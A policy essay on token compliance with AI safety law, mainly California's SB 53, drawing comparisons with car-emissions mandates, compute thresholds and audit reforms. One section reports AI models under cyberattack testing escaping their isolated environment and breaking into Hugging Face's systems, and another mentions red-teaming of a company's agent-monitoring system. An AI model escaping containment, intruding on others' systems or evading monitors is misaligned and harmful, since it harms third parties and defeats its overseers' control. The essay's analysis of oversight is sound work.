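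SB 53 makes that defence harder. The report it requires with each new frontier model must summarise the results of the risk assessments made under the company's framework. If OpenAI assigned tiers to these models, the summary should presumably include them. If it didn't, it would have to explain why tiers were inappropriate or impracticable for three releases in a row. A reader could guess that Astra's "critical" rating corresponds to the third tier for cyberattacks, because the descriptions are similar. But the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so a reader would have no basis for guessing the loss-of-control tier.

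This is the best evidence so far of decoupling between a company's legal framework and its work. OpenAI seems to have used one document to decide on three releases while giving the state a different one. Staff may instead have assigned the tiers internally and overlooked publishing them. That would be poor compliance with a transparency law, but it would mean the framework had some influence on the company's decisions.

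No enforcement action by the attorney general appears to have become public by early December 2026. That doesn't show that OpenAI complied, because the attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state may also have information that outsiders don't, because companies must send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and employees can report violations confidentially.

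Case reports like these can't show how often companies break their frameworks. The Midas Project looks for violations mostly in public documents, so it has more to examine when a company discloses more. A missing tier also can't show that OpenAI neglected the underlying safety work. The cases are better evidence about the law itself. They show that a company and its critics can read the same promise in opposite ways, and that no independent body decides who is right before the model is released.

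### Precise promises are riskier

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its framework but lets the company decide how strict that framework is. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that scores above 20% on a hacking test until outside experts have approved its safeguards. Another promises to apply "appropriate safeguards" to dangerous models. Both then release a model that scores 25%, with identical safeguards and no outside approval. The first has clearly broken its promise. To win a case against the second, the attorney general would have to prove that the safeguards were inappropriate, probably against testimony from the company's own experts.

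The two developers did the same safety work, but the one that told the public more faces greater legal risk. A company's lawyers will notice this when they draft its framework.

xAI showed how much trouble a number can cause even before the law took effect. A week after it published its 50% limit on the MASK dishonesty test in August 2025, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit, which looks like bunching but could be a coincidence. Nobody could have made Gallagher's accusation on the basis of the general statement that later replaced the limit.

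Google's commitment left more room for interpretation. It had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that it had done further evaluations and that the model was safe to launch. Most people would call a rise from 31.1% to 84.6% a material increase, but Google never defined the term.

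The fine alone is too small to explain why a company would be so careful with its wording. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, which is more than $1 million every half hour. A court ruling that a company had broken a safety law could cost it far more in lost customers, other lawsuits and stricter legislation. The law also doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company can't be sure it would pay for only one.

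Precise promises were uncomfortable even when voluntary. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, since the alternative might be a commercially disastrous slowdown. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But a strict threshold can distort a company's tests as well as the wording of its policy, and legal enforcement would probably add to that pressure.

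A company that expects to break a promise can also change it first. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish and justify a material change. The law's wording apparently allows a company to loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and tell the public a few weeks later. OpenAI's legal framework allows the same 30 days. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to publish changes no later than the day they take effect.

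Gallagher expects companies that write their own rules to converge on the weakest ones. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the law's flexibility may be a strength, because AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Both may be right, since a legislature that can't write good technical rules may still get poor ones by leaving the job to companies. There is little evidence of convergence so far. Zhu's comparison of framework versions showed no obvious effect from SB 53, and companies have some reason to look more careful than their rivals.

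Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, counts the level of detail in frameworks among California's early choices that will shape how the state manages risks for years. Without that detail, independent checks would not be enough, because an auditor could confirm that a company had applied "appropriate" safeguards without learning whether they were any good.

### The intrusion that fell outside the law

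In July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had contained an AI agent that had broken into its systems. The following week, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing the models, including an unreleased one, in a setup that made them less likely than usual to refuse to carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet.

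The state said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Yet few events would seem to fit the law's purpose better, since the legislature had named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among its concerns. The table compares what happened with the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident".

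| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that injures or kills someone | No reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on anything like this scale |
| Loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone | OpenAI arguably lost control, but no reported injuries |
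| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | The closest match, but open to argument |

A lawyer for OpenAI could say that exploiting a software flaw is not the same as deceiving the developer, or that the models were in a test at the time. A critic could answer that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would escape. The exception for tests is sensible because researchers often provoke deception on purpose and shouldn't have to file a report each time they succeed. Anthropic uses almost the same wording in its own policy proposal. But the exception makes much less sense when a model in a test breaks into another company's systems.

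The law would probably have applied to the intrusion if it covered loss of control without an injury. Pho reported that Wiener, the law's author, thinks it was a mistake to replace the bill Newsom vetoed with a narrower one. The intrusion is not an example of token compliance, however. If the state is right, OpenAI had no duty to report it, so it had nothing to comply with.

OpenAI also has a duty to follow its own Frontier Governance Framework, in which it writes that it runs models in isolated environments with restricted outside connections "by default". The models escaped from such an environment, but having a safeguard fail is different from never putting one in place. In August the attorneys general of Iowa and other states complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that the environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). That criticism comes closer to alleging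 a broken promise, but those states can't enforce California's law.

OpenAI's response also suggests that, of its two documents, the Preparedness Framework matters more inside the company. OpenAI said it would review the incident under that framework, and in August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

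### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law.

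OpenAI may have a commercial motive for its request. It said that its new safeguards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research, so a law that put similar burdens on its competitors would help it. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that the changes could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made much the same argument when it opposed state rules in 2025, warning Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

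Kimura also thought that the protections might be necessary. A company can ask for a good rule for selfish reasons. The size of the moat would depend on whom the changes covered. If the new duties had the same revenue threshold as SB 53's heaviest ones, they would not apply to most start-ups. They could still hurt a large competitor that had spent less on security, but part of their purpose would be to make that company spend more.

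The request was also narrower than it sounds, because OpenAI defined the serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but apparently not a model that escaped from its test environment and was caught before it reached anyone else, or one that deceived only OpenAI.

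## Thresholds and borders: how firms and products stay outside a rule

Firms sometimes arrange to stay outside a rule, though there is no sign that OpenAI designed its July test so that the break-in at Hugging Face would fall outside SB 53. Companies can keep a product, or the whole company, on the favourable side of a legal threshold, or keep the product out of the places where the rule applies. Some only move under a looser part of the same rule, which is still compliance and can be token compliance in the strict sense.

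### How to find bunching

An outsider can't tell from one car weighing 1,251 kg whether its maker added weight to get past a threshold at 1,250 kg. If far more cars than expected weigh just over 1,250 kg, some makers probably did. Bunching analysis estimates the size of this excess.

To measure bunching, economists count the products in narrow bands, set aside the bands near the threshold, and fit a smooth curve through the rest. They use the curve to estimate how many products each band near the threshold would have held if the threshold did not exist. The bunching is the number of products in excess of that estimate on the favourable side of the threshold.

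In this invented example, a country lets cars of 1,250 kg or more meet a looser fuel-economy standard. Away from the threshold, each weight band has two fewer models than the one before it, so an economist assumes the same pattern would have held near the threshold without the rule.

| Weight (kg) | Models expected without the threshold | Models on sale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,190–1,209 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
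| 1,210–1,229 | 48 | 40 | −8 |
| 1,230–1,249 | 46 | 22 | −24 |
| 1,250–1,269 | 44 | 76 | +32 |
| 1,270–1,289 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

There are 32 more models than expected just above the threshold and 32 fewer than expected just below it. Carmakers seem to have made 32 models heavier, by about 25 kg each if every car was in the middle of its weight band. We can't tell from the analysis which 32 of the 76 they were.

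The curve is the weak point, because nobody can observe the market without the threshold. Some of the pile-up may exist only because engineers like round numbers. One good check is whether the pile-up moves when the government moves the threshold. Another is to look for a gap on the unfavourable side, since hardly anyone should sell a car of 1,249 kg if one more kilogram would bring a looser standard. However, *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022), a technical paper on the method, reports that real data typically show a spread-out pile-up with no gap, which mistakes and practical obstacles can explain. The 22 models left in the example might belong to companies that had finished their designs before the rule came in.

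### Cars that just qualify

The US Gas Guzzler Tax, which dates from 1978, applies to new cars with low fuel economy and rises in steps. The tax is zero on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 on one rated at 22.4. Economists call a jump like this a notch. Over 150,000 miles, the first car uses about 30 gallons less petrol than the second. At the $41 per ton of carbon dioxide that Pinter and Armitage used, this prevents about $11 of climate damage, far less than the $1,000 in tax that the carmaker avoids.

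Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, looked for responses to this tax and to the fuel-economy labels on new cars. The steps in the tax fall at ratings ending in .5. The labels create similar steps by rounding to a whole number, so 29.5 becomes 30 and 29.4 becomes 29. If carmakers ignored the steps, ratings ending in .4 and .5 should be about equally common. Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers had instead manipulated their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for the better treatment. No tax depended on the labels, so carmakers apparently thought it was worth the effort just to show buyers a slightly better number.

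They also studied a 2007 Canadian scheme that taxed some cars and gave rebates for others, according to R&D World, which quoted Slemrod as saying that notches are "ubiquitous" despite their bad reputation among economists. A carmaker might clear a notch by slightly re-engineering a car. This is fairly harmless in itself, since a car that really improves from 22.4 to 22.5 burns a little less fuel. But the carmaker earns nothing for the larger improvement of raising a car from 22.0 to 22.3, even if it could do so cheaply.

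Japan's rule had a worse side effect. Its fuel-economy targets fell in steps as cars got heavier, so a carmaker could comply by making a car either more efficient or heavy enough for an easier target. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) showed that carmakers had added weight in response. Its data covered ten years and two changes to the rules, according to E2e, a research group that studies energy efficiency. Cars bunched at the weights where the targets dropped, and the bunching moved when the government changed those thresholds, which is hard to explain by a preference for round numbers.

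In an earlier draft, Ito and Sallee reported that about 10% of Japanese vehicles bunched at the weight thresholds. They put the harm from the extra weight at $1,500 per affected car, or $700 million a year, which implies roughly 470,000 affected cars. Much of that harm is the greater danger a heavier car poses to people in other vehicles. The dollar estimates changed between drafts, so they are best treated as rough.

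Ito and Sallee also used a later subsidy for cars that beat their target. They compared cars sold in 2008, before the subsidy, with those sold in 2012 to see how carmakers traded extra weight against better fuel economy. The makers of the heavier cars had complied with the standard partly by adding weight, which increases fuel use. This is token compliance, and economists could identify it without any executive admitting to it.

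### Training compute as a threshold

The number of operations used to train an AI model plays much the same part in AI law as weight did in Japan. Legislators use it as a proxy to pick out models that might be dangerous, because a company can count operations long before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

A company can't stay under California's threshold of 10^26 operations by splitting training into stages, because the count is cumulative. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and SB 53 applies.

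The EU's threshold for presuming that a model carries systemic risk is also cumulative but ten times lower, at 10^25. The European Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition doesn't mention, so the same model could have a higher count under the EU's rules. A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as carrying systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't. A developer therefore gains less by stopping just short of the EU's threshold than by stopping just short of California's.

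*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compared ways of measuring AI progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had used less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably less (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

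According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training. So most of the year's Claude models were apparently not frontier models under SB 53, and the law did not require a report with each of them. Anthropic was publishing system cards before SB 53 existed, so readers may not have lost anything yet. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" may not include the largest models, Mythos and Fable, which could have exceeded the threshold. If any Claude model did, Anthropic still has to publish and follow a safety framework. SB 53 would not apply at all to a company whose models all stayed below 10^26.

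That could happen to a leading developer. Kaplan thought a company might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

### Efficient or evasive?

A company can fall below the threshold without trying to avoid the rule. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that took 2.7 × 10^26 operations to train would take 9 × 10^25 a year later, which is below California's threshold. After three years it would take 10^25, which is the European threshold. The rate is invented, but it isn't in dispute that the computation needed is falling, and computation is expensive enough that companies would want these savings even without SB 53. Companies have often used such savings to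 train bigger models instead. They can also use them for experiments, which take a lot of computation but don't count towards any one model's total.

Anthropic's lobbying makes deliberate avoidance less likely in its case. Since June 2026 it has asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25, as *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, also noted. A company trying to keep its models under 10^26 would be unlikely to ask for a lower threshold, or to announce how many of its models were under the current one. "Considerably less" also doesn't sound like bunching, since a company avoiding the threshold would gain nothing by stopping far below it.

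But outsiders can't run a bunching test to settle the matter. Ito and Sallee had ten years of cars with published weights. Only a handful of companies train models near 10^26 operations, each releases a few a year, and they mostly keep secret how much computation they use. A dozen points are too few to fit a smooth curve, especially when the typical amount may change a lot from one year to the next.

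Outside estimates are far too imprecise to detect bunching, which would require distinguishing 9.9 × 10^25 operations from 1.01 × 10^26. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26, three times the Californian threshold. After Anthropic's disclosure, he considered how the figure could be a quarter of that, about 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

Regulators could know more, because the EU's technical documentation has to cover the computation used in training, and the AI Office can ask for it. But the office would still have too few models for a statistical test, and would do better to look at individual decisions. A training run that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations while the model was still improving quickly would be suspicious, particularly if the engineers had planned a longer one.

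### What a better threshold would have to measure

One fix is to measure something closer to danger than computation, but some alternatives would be easier to game. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Each company would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

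Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could make its figure look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the final phase of pretraining, as 机器之心 explained. To make the finished model look less capable, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Loss can also misrank models' capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would have stopped only the weaker model.

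Kaplan also objects that, as with the heavier Japanese cars, a company facing a limit on pretraining might put a smaller model through much more reinforcement learning. He thinks this is riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model bad habits. Anthropic compared four models given the same later training. The smallest scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. This evidence is preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test. SB 53 at least avoids pushing companies this way, since its compute count includes reinforcement learning.

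The law's other threshold is $500 million in revenue over the previous year. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, this includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't get under the threshold by moving its sales into a subsidiary. Few companies would want to shrink to get under it either. If the extra duties cost $2 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it would give up at most $10 million in sales to escape them, so only a company expecting revenue between $500 million and $510 million would have reason to shrink.

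A bigger weakness is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost nothing to sell stays below the threshold without doing anything to avoid the rule. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings, which ETO AGORA reproduces, that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

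California may now be moving toward rules without a threshold. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that included baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A rule with no threshold would eliminate bunching, but it would also put duties on small companies whose models endanger nobody, which is why legislatures set thresholds. The recommendations are not law, and their effects would depend largely on how demanding the baseline was.

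### Products that stop at the border

Carmakers sold compliance cars mainly where the mandate applied, and the travel provision made it even cheaper to sell them in just one state. Technology companies more often withhold a product from the place with the rule. Most examples come from the EU.

Google opened its Bard chatbot to Britain and the United States in March 2023 and to most of the world in May. The EU had to wait until July, because Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information first. Britain had kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU, so the wording of the law can't explain the delay by itself, and the Irish regulator's questions probably mattered more.

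In the opposite case, Meta launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, in Britain in July 2023 but in the EU only in December. The more likely cause of the delay is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine people's data across services, because Britain had no equivalent in force. When Threads launched in the EU, Meta let people there browse it without creating a profile.

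In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features, from the EU that year because the Digital Markets Act might force it to compromise users' security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took this as practically an admission that the features would restrict competition. Apple Intelligence came to European iPhones in spring 2025, in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so some of the delay may have been for translation. Apple also had an interest in making the law look burdensome.

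When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the versions that handle images. Europeans could still use products that others had built with those versions. The files were on the internet, so the licence could not physically keep them out of Europe, but it let Meta say that it had not offered them there.

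While their products were absent from Europe, these companies were outside the rule, not complying minimally with it, and Europeans got neither the products nor their risks. OpenAI's dispute with Italy is more useful for judging regional versions, because the product came back with changes. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later. New users in Italy had to confirm their age, and people across the EU got a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. OpenAI also added a setting that let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training.

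### The Brussels effect

That last setting is a small example of what Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in 2012. Companies often follow an EU rule worldwide because the EU is too large a market to abandon and offering two versions of a product costs more than offering one. Apple put USB-C sockets on its new iPhones everywhere in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline for a common charger. Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to its customers worldwide in 2018.

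Facebook did the opposite that year. Its users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, so the GDPR would have covered them all. Shortly before the law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to contracts with its American company. It said they would get the same privacy controls as Europeans. But regulators can't use the GDPR's fines, which run up to 4% of worldwide revenue, to enforce controls that a company offers voluntarily.

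Whether a rule spreads depends a good deal on what it costs to keep two versions of a product. A company might have 40 million users outside the EU and spend $20 million a year to run a separate European version. If a privacy setting costs $3 per user each year, extending it to everyone would cost $120 million more, so the company would offer it only in Europe. If the setting cost only 20 cents per user, extending it would cost $8 million, and the company would run a single version.

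For AI products, the result of this calculation depends on the kind of rule. A company can very cheaply switch on a form or a menu option for one country, but it can't cheaply train a second model without the data that European law makes awkward to use. Rules about training should therefore spread further than rules about settings. Paperwork also spreads easily. OpenAI wrote one legal framework for both California and the EU, and anyone in the world can read a published training-data summary.

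When governments copy a rule from elsewhere, they can also copy its weaknesses. Ziosi notes that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to 机器之心, New York also uses 10^26 operations as its threshold, so a model efficient enough to stay below California's threshold may well stay below New York's too.

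### Token compliance or local law?

Offering a right to Europeans but not to Brazilians is not in itself token compliance. The EU passed the GDPR to protect people in the EU, and a form that lets them keep their data out of a training set serves that purpose if it works. If Brazilians deserve the same right, that is a reason for Brazil to require it or for the company to offer it voluntarily.

The regional version becomes token when it does little for the people the rule protects. In November 2023, Meta gave Europeans a choice between consenting to personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram and paying a monthly subscription, at first €9.99 on the web. The law required a choice, and Meta offered one, but at a price most people could be expected to refuse. Meta argued that courts had accepted the model. The European Commission decided that it broke the Digital Markets Act because Meta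 had not offered an equivalent service that used less personal data, and fined the company €200 million in April 2025.

Comparing a required feature with one the company wants people to use can help show why the required one exists. If the company puts the European objection form behind several menus and asks for a written reason, but gives a new chatbot a button on the home screen, the form is probably there to satisfy the regulator. Usage figures would help, though low use could also mean that few people object.

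Limiting a safety measure to one place matters much more when the harm can cross borders. An electric car in Los Angeles makes the air there cleaner, so selling it only there still serves one of the ZEV mandate's purposes. But if an AI company turned on a safeguard against helping someone make a biological weapon only for users in California, an attacker could log in from Nevada, and Californians would be hardly any safer.

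## Tests of remedies: audits, credit rules and penalties

Hardly anyone has properly tested a remedy for token compliance. In the best test, four economists worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change how it assigned, paid and checked factory auditors.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor. The scheme's written rules included safeguards. For example, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban an auditor who filed false reports.

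But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical plant would have cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. A reputation for leniency also helped auditors win customers.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the rest on the old one.

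| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at whatever price it negotiated | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well the readings matched the colleges' |

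Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants on the old system, again without warning. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

Readings can pile up just under a limit without any cheating if plants clean up only as much as they have to. But the colleges' readings showed that the pollution itself wasn't bunched there, so the auditors must have been making numbers up. That is fraud rather than token compliance, but it grew out of letting companies pick and pay their own auditors, which most plans for auditing AI companies would still do.

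Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants on the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the difference. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants on the old system and falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were real, since the plants had long records of violations.

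Yet the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, from 57% under the old system to about 60% under the new one, and the difference could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or had their electricity cut off in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the figure was under 10%. A plant at 1.4 times the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. Better audits made plants respond to the rule as the regulator enforced it, which was much looser than the written rule.

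Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they called these numbers far from definitive. They tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution at plants on the new system jumped when the bonus began. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since auditors could have taken the money and carried on as before.

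The reform also made no clear difference to the number of missing audits. Roughly 30% of the plants filed no report in each year. Audits of hiring tools are missing in New York City too, and more honest auditors wouldn't solve that problem either.

Some of this would be hard to copy for AI. The colleges could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and a second auditor might reasonably disagree with the first. Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations are qualified to audit a leading AI developer. The payment system would be easier. Developers could pay into a common fund that hired the auditors, so no auditor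 would depend on pleasing a particular company. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked this way.

### Simulating a stricter mandate

Nobody has randomly assigned carmakers to different versions of an electric-car mandate, so the next best test is a simulation. *How to design a zero-emissions vehicle mandate*, by Bhardwaj, Axsen and McCollum, models a national mandate in Canada that rises from 5% of new sales in 2020 to 30% in 2030.

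The model treats the Canadian car industry as a single company. It looks ahead to 2030 and sets its prices, research spending, number of electric models and investment in chargers to earn as much profit as it can. Buyers then choose cars according to price, fuel costs, range, charging and the choice of models. Half of them are mildly reluctant to buy an electric car, 35% strongly dislike the idea and 15% are enthusiasts. The company doesn't have to meet the quota, but if it falls short it pays:

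penalty bill = penalty per credit × (credits required − credits earned)

The table shows electric cars' share of new sales in 2030, including plug-in hybrids, without credit banking. In the California-style version, a battery car earns two credits and a plug-in hybrid earns 0.75.

| Penalty per missing credit (Canadian dollars) | One credit per electric car | California-style credits |
|---|---|---|
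| $2,500 | 13.4% | 10.7% |
| $5,000 | 20.2% | 14.2% |
| $7,500 | 27.1% | 18.1% |
| $10,000 | 30.0% | 21.5% |

Without any mandate, electric cars made up 8% of sales. With a penalty of $5,000 per missing credit and one credit per electric car, the industry ends up about ten credits short for every 100 cars it sells. It pays roughly $49,000 in penalties, or $490 per car sold, because selling more electric cars would cost even more. With a $10,000 penalty, the electric share rises to the required 30% and stops there. The industry still does the minimum, but that minimum now meets the government's requirement, which may be all a penalty can achieve.

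Bhardwaj and colleagues say sales are lower under California-style credits because a company can comply with fewer cars if some of them earn extra credits. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the reason. With a $10,000 penalty, just over 70% of the electric cars were plug-in hybrids, so the average electric car earned about 1.1 credits. The industry would then have had about 24 credits per 100 cars, six fewer than required. For a company short of credits, selling a hybrid saves $7,500 in penalties, compared with $10,000 if every electric car earns one credit. This smaller saving may explain much of the difference in sales. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two effects.

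Giving every electric car one credit encourages a different token response, which is to sell plug-in hybrids. They made up almost 90% of electric sales under that rule because they were cheaper to build for most of the decade and more popular with buyers. A hybrid earns its credit even if the owner never plugs it in. The model assumes that owners drive 70% of their distance on electricity, which fits Canadian data, but the figure was only about 40% in China and the Netherlands.

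Banking made little difference. It encouraged the company to sell more electric cars early and fewer later, which lowered the 2030 share from 30% to 28.3% at the highest penalty.

The strictest version cut the industry's profits in 2030 by 28% and consumer surplus by 20%. It still cost less per tonne of carbon dioxide than the $2,500 penalty, at $735 compared with $819, using an 8% discount rate and counting buyers' fuel savings. But even after converting the currency, both costs are many times the $41 of damage per ton that Pinter and Armitage assumed. They also leave out health benefits. The simulation is therefore more useful as evidence for designing a mandate than for deciding whether to have one.

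It also leaves out trading, because its single company has no rivals to buy credits from. That company can pay the penalty and owe nothing more, whereas a Californian carmaker that paid still owed the missing credits. California's $5,000 penalty was therefore tougher than the one in the table's $5,000 row. The results depend heavily on battery prices and on how quickly buyers come to accept electric cars, although the ranking of the designs mostly stayed the same when Bhardwaj and colleagues varied their assumptions.

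### California's own repairs

California has tried several remedies. It ended the travel provision for battery cars, so carmakers could no longer satisfy ten states' rules by selling cars in only one, which had been the cheapest way to comply. It also tied credits to range, so a converted petrol car with a short range earned fewer. A later minimum range requirement would stop such a car from earning any credits.

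Most of the converted cars had disappeared by 2021, as one would expect if the first two changes worked. But both took effect in 2018, when the quota also rose and battery prices were falling, so there is no way to tell how much each change contributed.

Each repair also left companies a new minimum to aim for. After the travel provision ended, a company could buy credits for the other states instead of selling cars there. Under the range formula, a car reached the four-credit cap at 350 miles on the city test, or about 250 miles of official range, and a bigger battery earned no more credits. A car with that range is a much better token car than the 87-mile Fiat 500e, so the repair was worth making even if some companies still aimed for the minimum.

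UC Davis' *ZEV pathway*, a manual for governments that want their own mandate, recommends minimum standards for battery capacity, range and durability. California's newest rules require a range of at least 200 miles and include a durability standard that tightens in 2030. Because the quotas are suspended, nobody knows yet how carmakers would respond, though some would probably build cars that barely exceed the minimum range.

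A minimum can also become outdated or exclude something useful. A cheap city car with a range of 150 miles might replace more petrol driving than a luxury car with 300, but it would earn no credit under a 200-mile minimum. If California had set that minimum in 1990, carmakers would probably have had no practical way to meet it. Any fixed standard for AI would have the same problem and would probably become outdated sooner.

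UC Davis also warns that carmakers may exploit gaps in a mandate's coverage. If it covers only passenger cars, they may sell more SUVs and trucks, and if it covers only new cars, they may register new ones as used. Closing these gaps means covering more companies, some of them small. The EU's carbon dioxide rules let makers of fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year apply for easier interim targets, which helps small firms but creates another threshold.

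### Inspectors inside AI companies

For AI, the closest thing to a test is a pair of short pilots. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee would have to a company's systems, staff and documents. In March 2026, one person from the nonprofit METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

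METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

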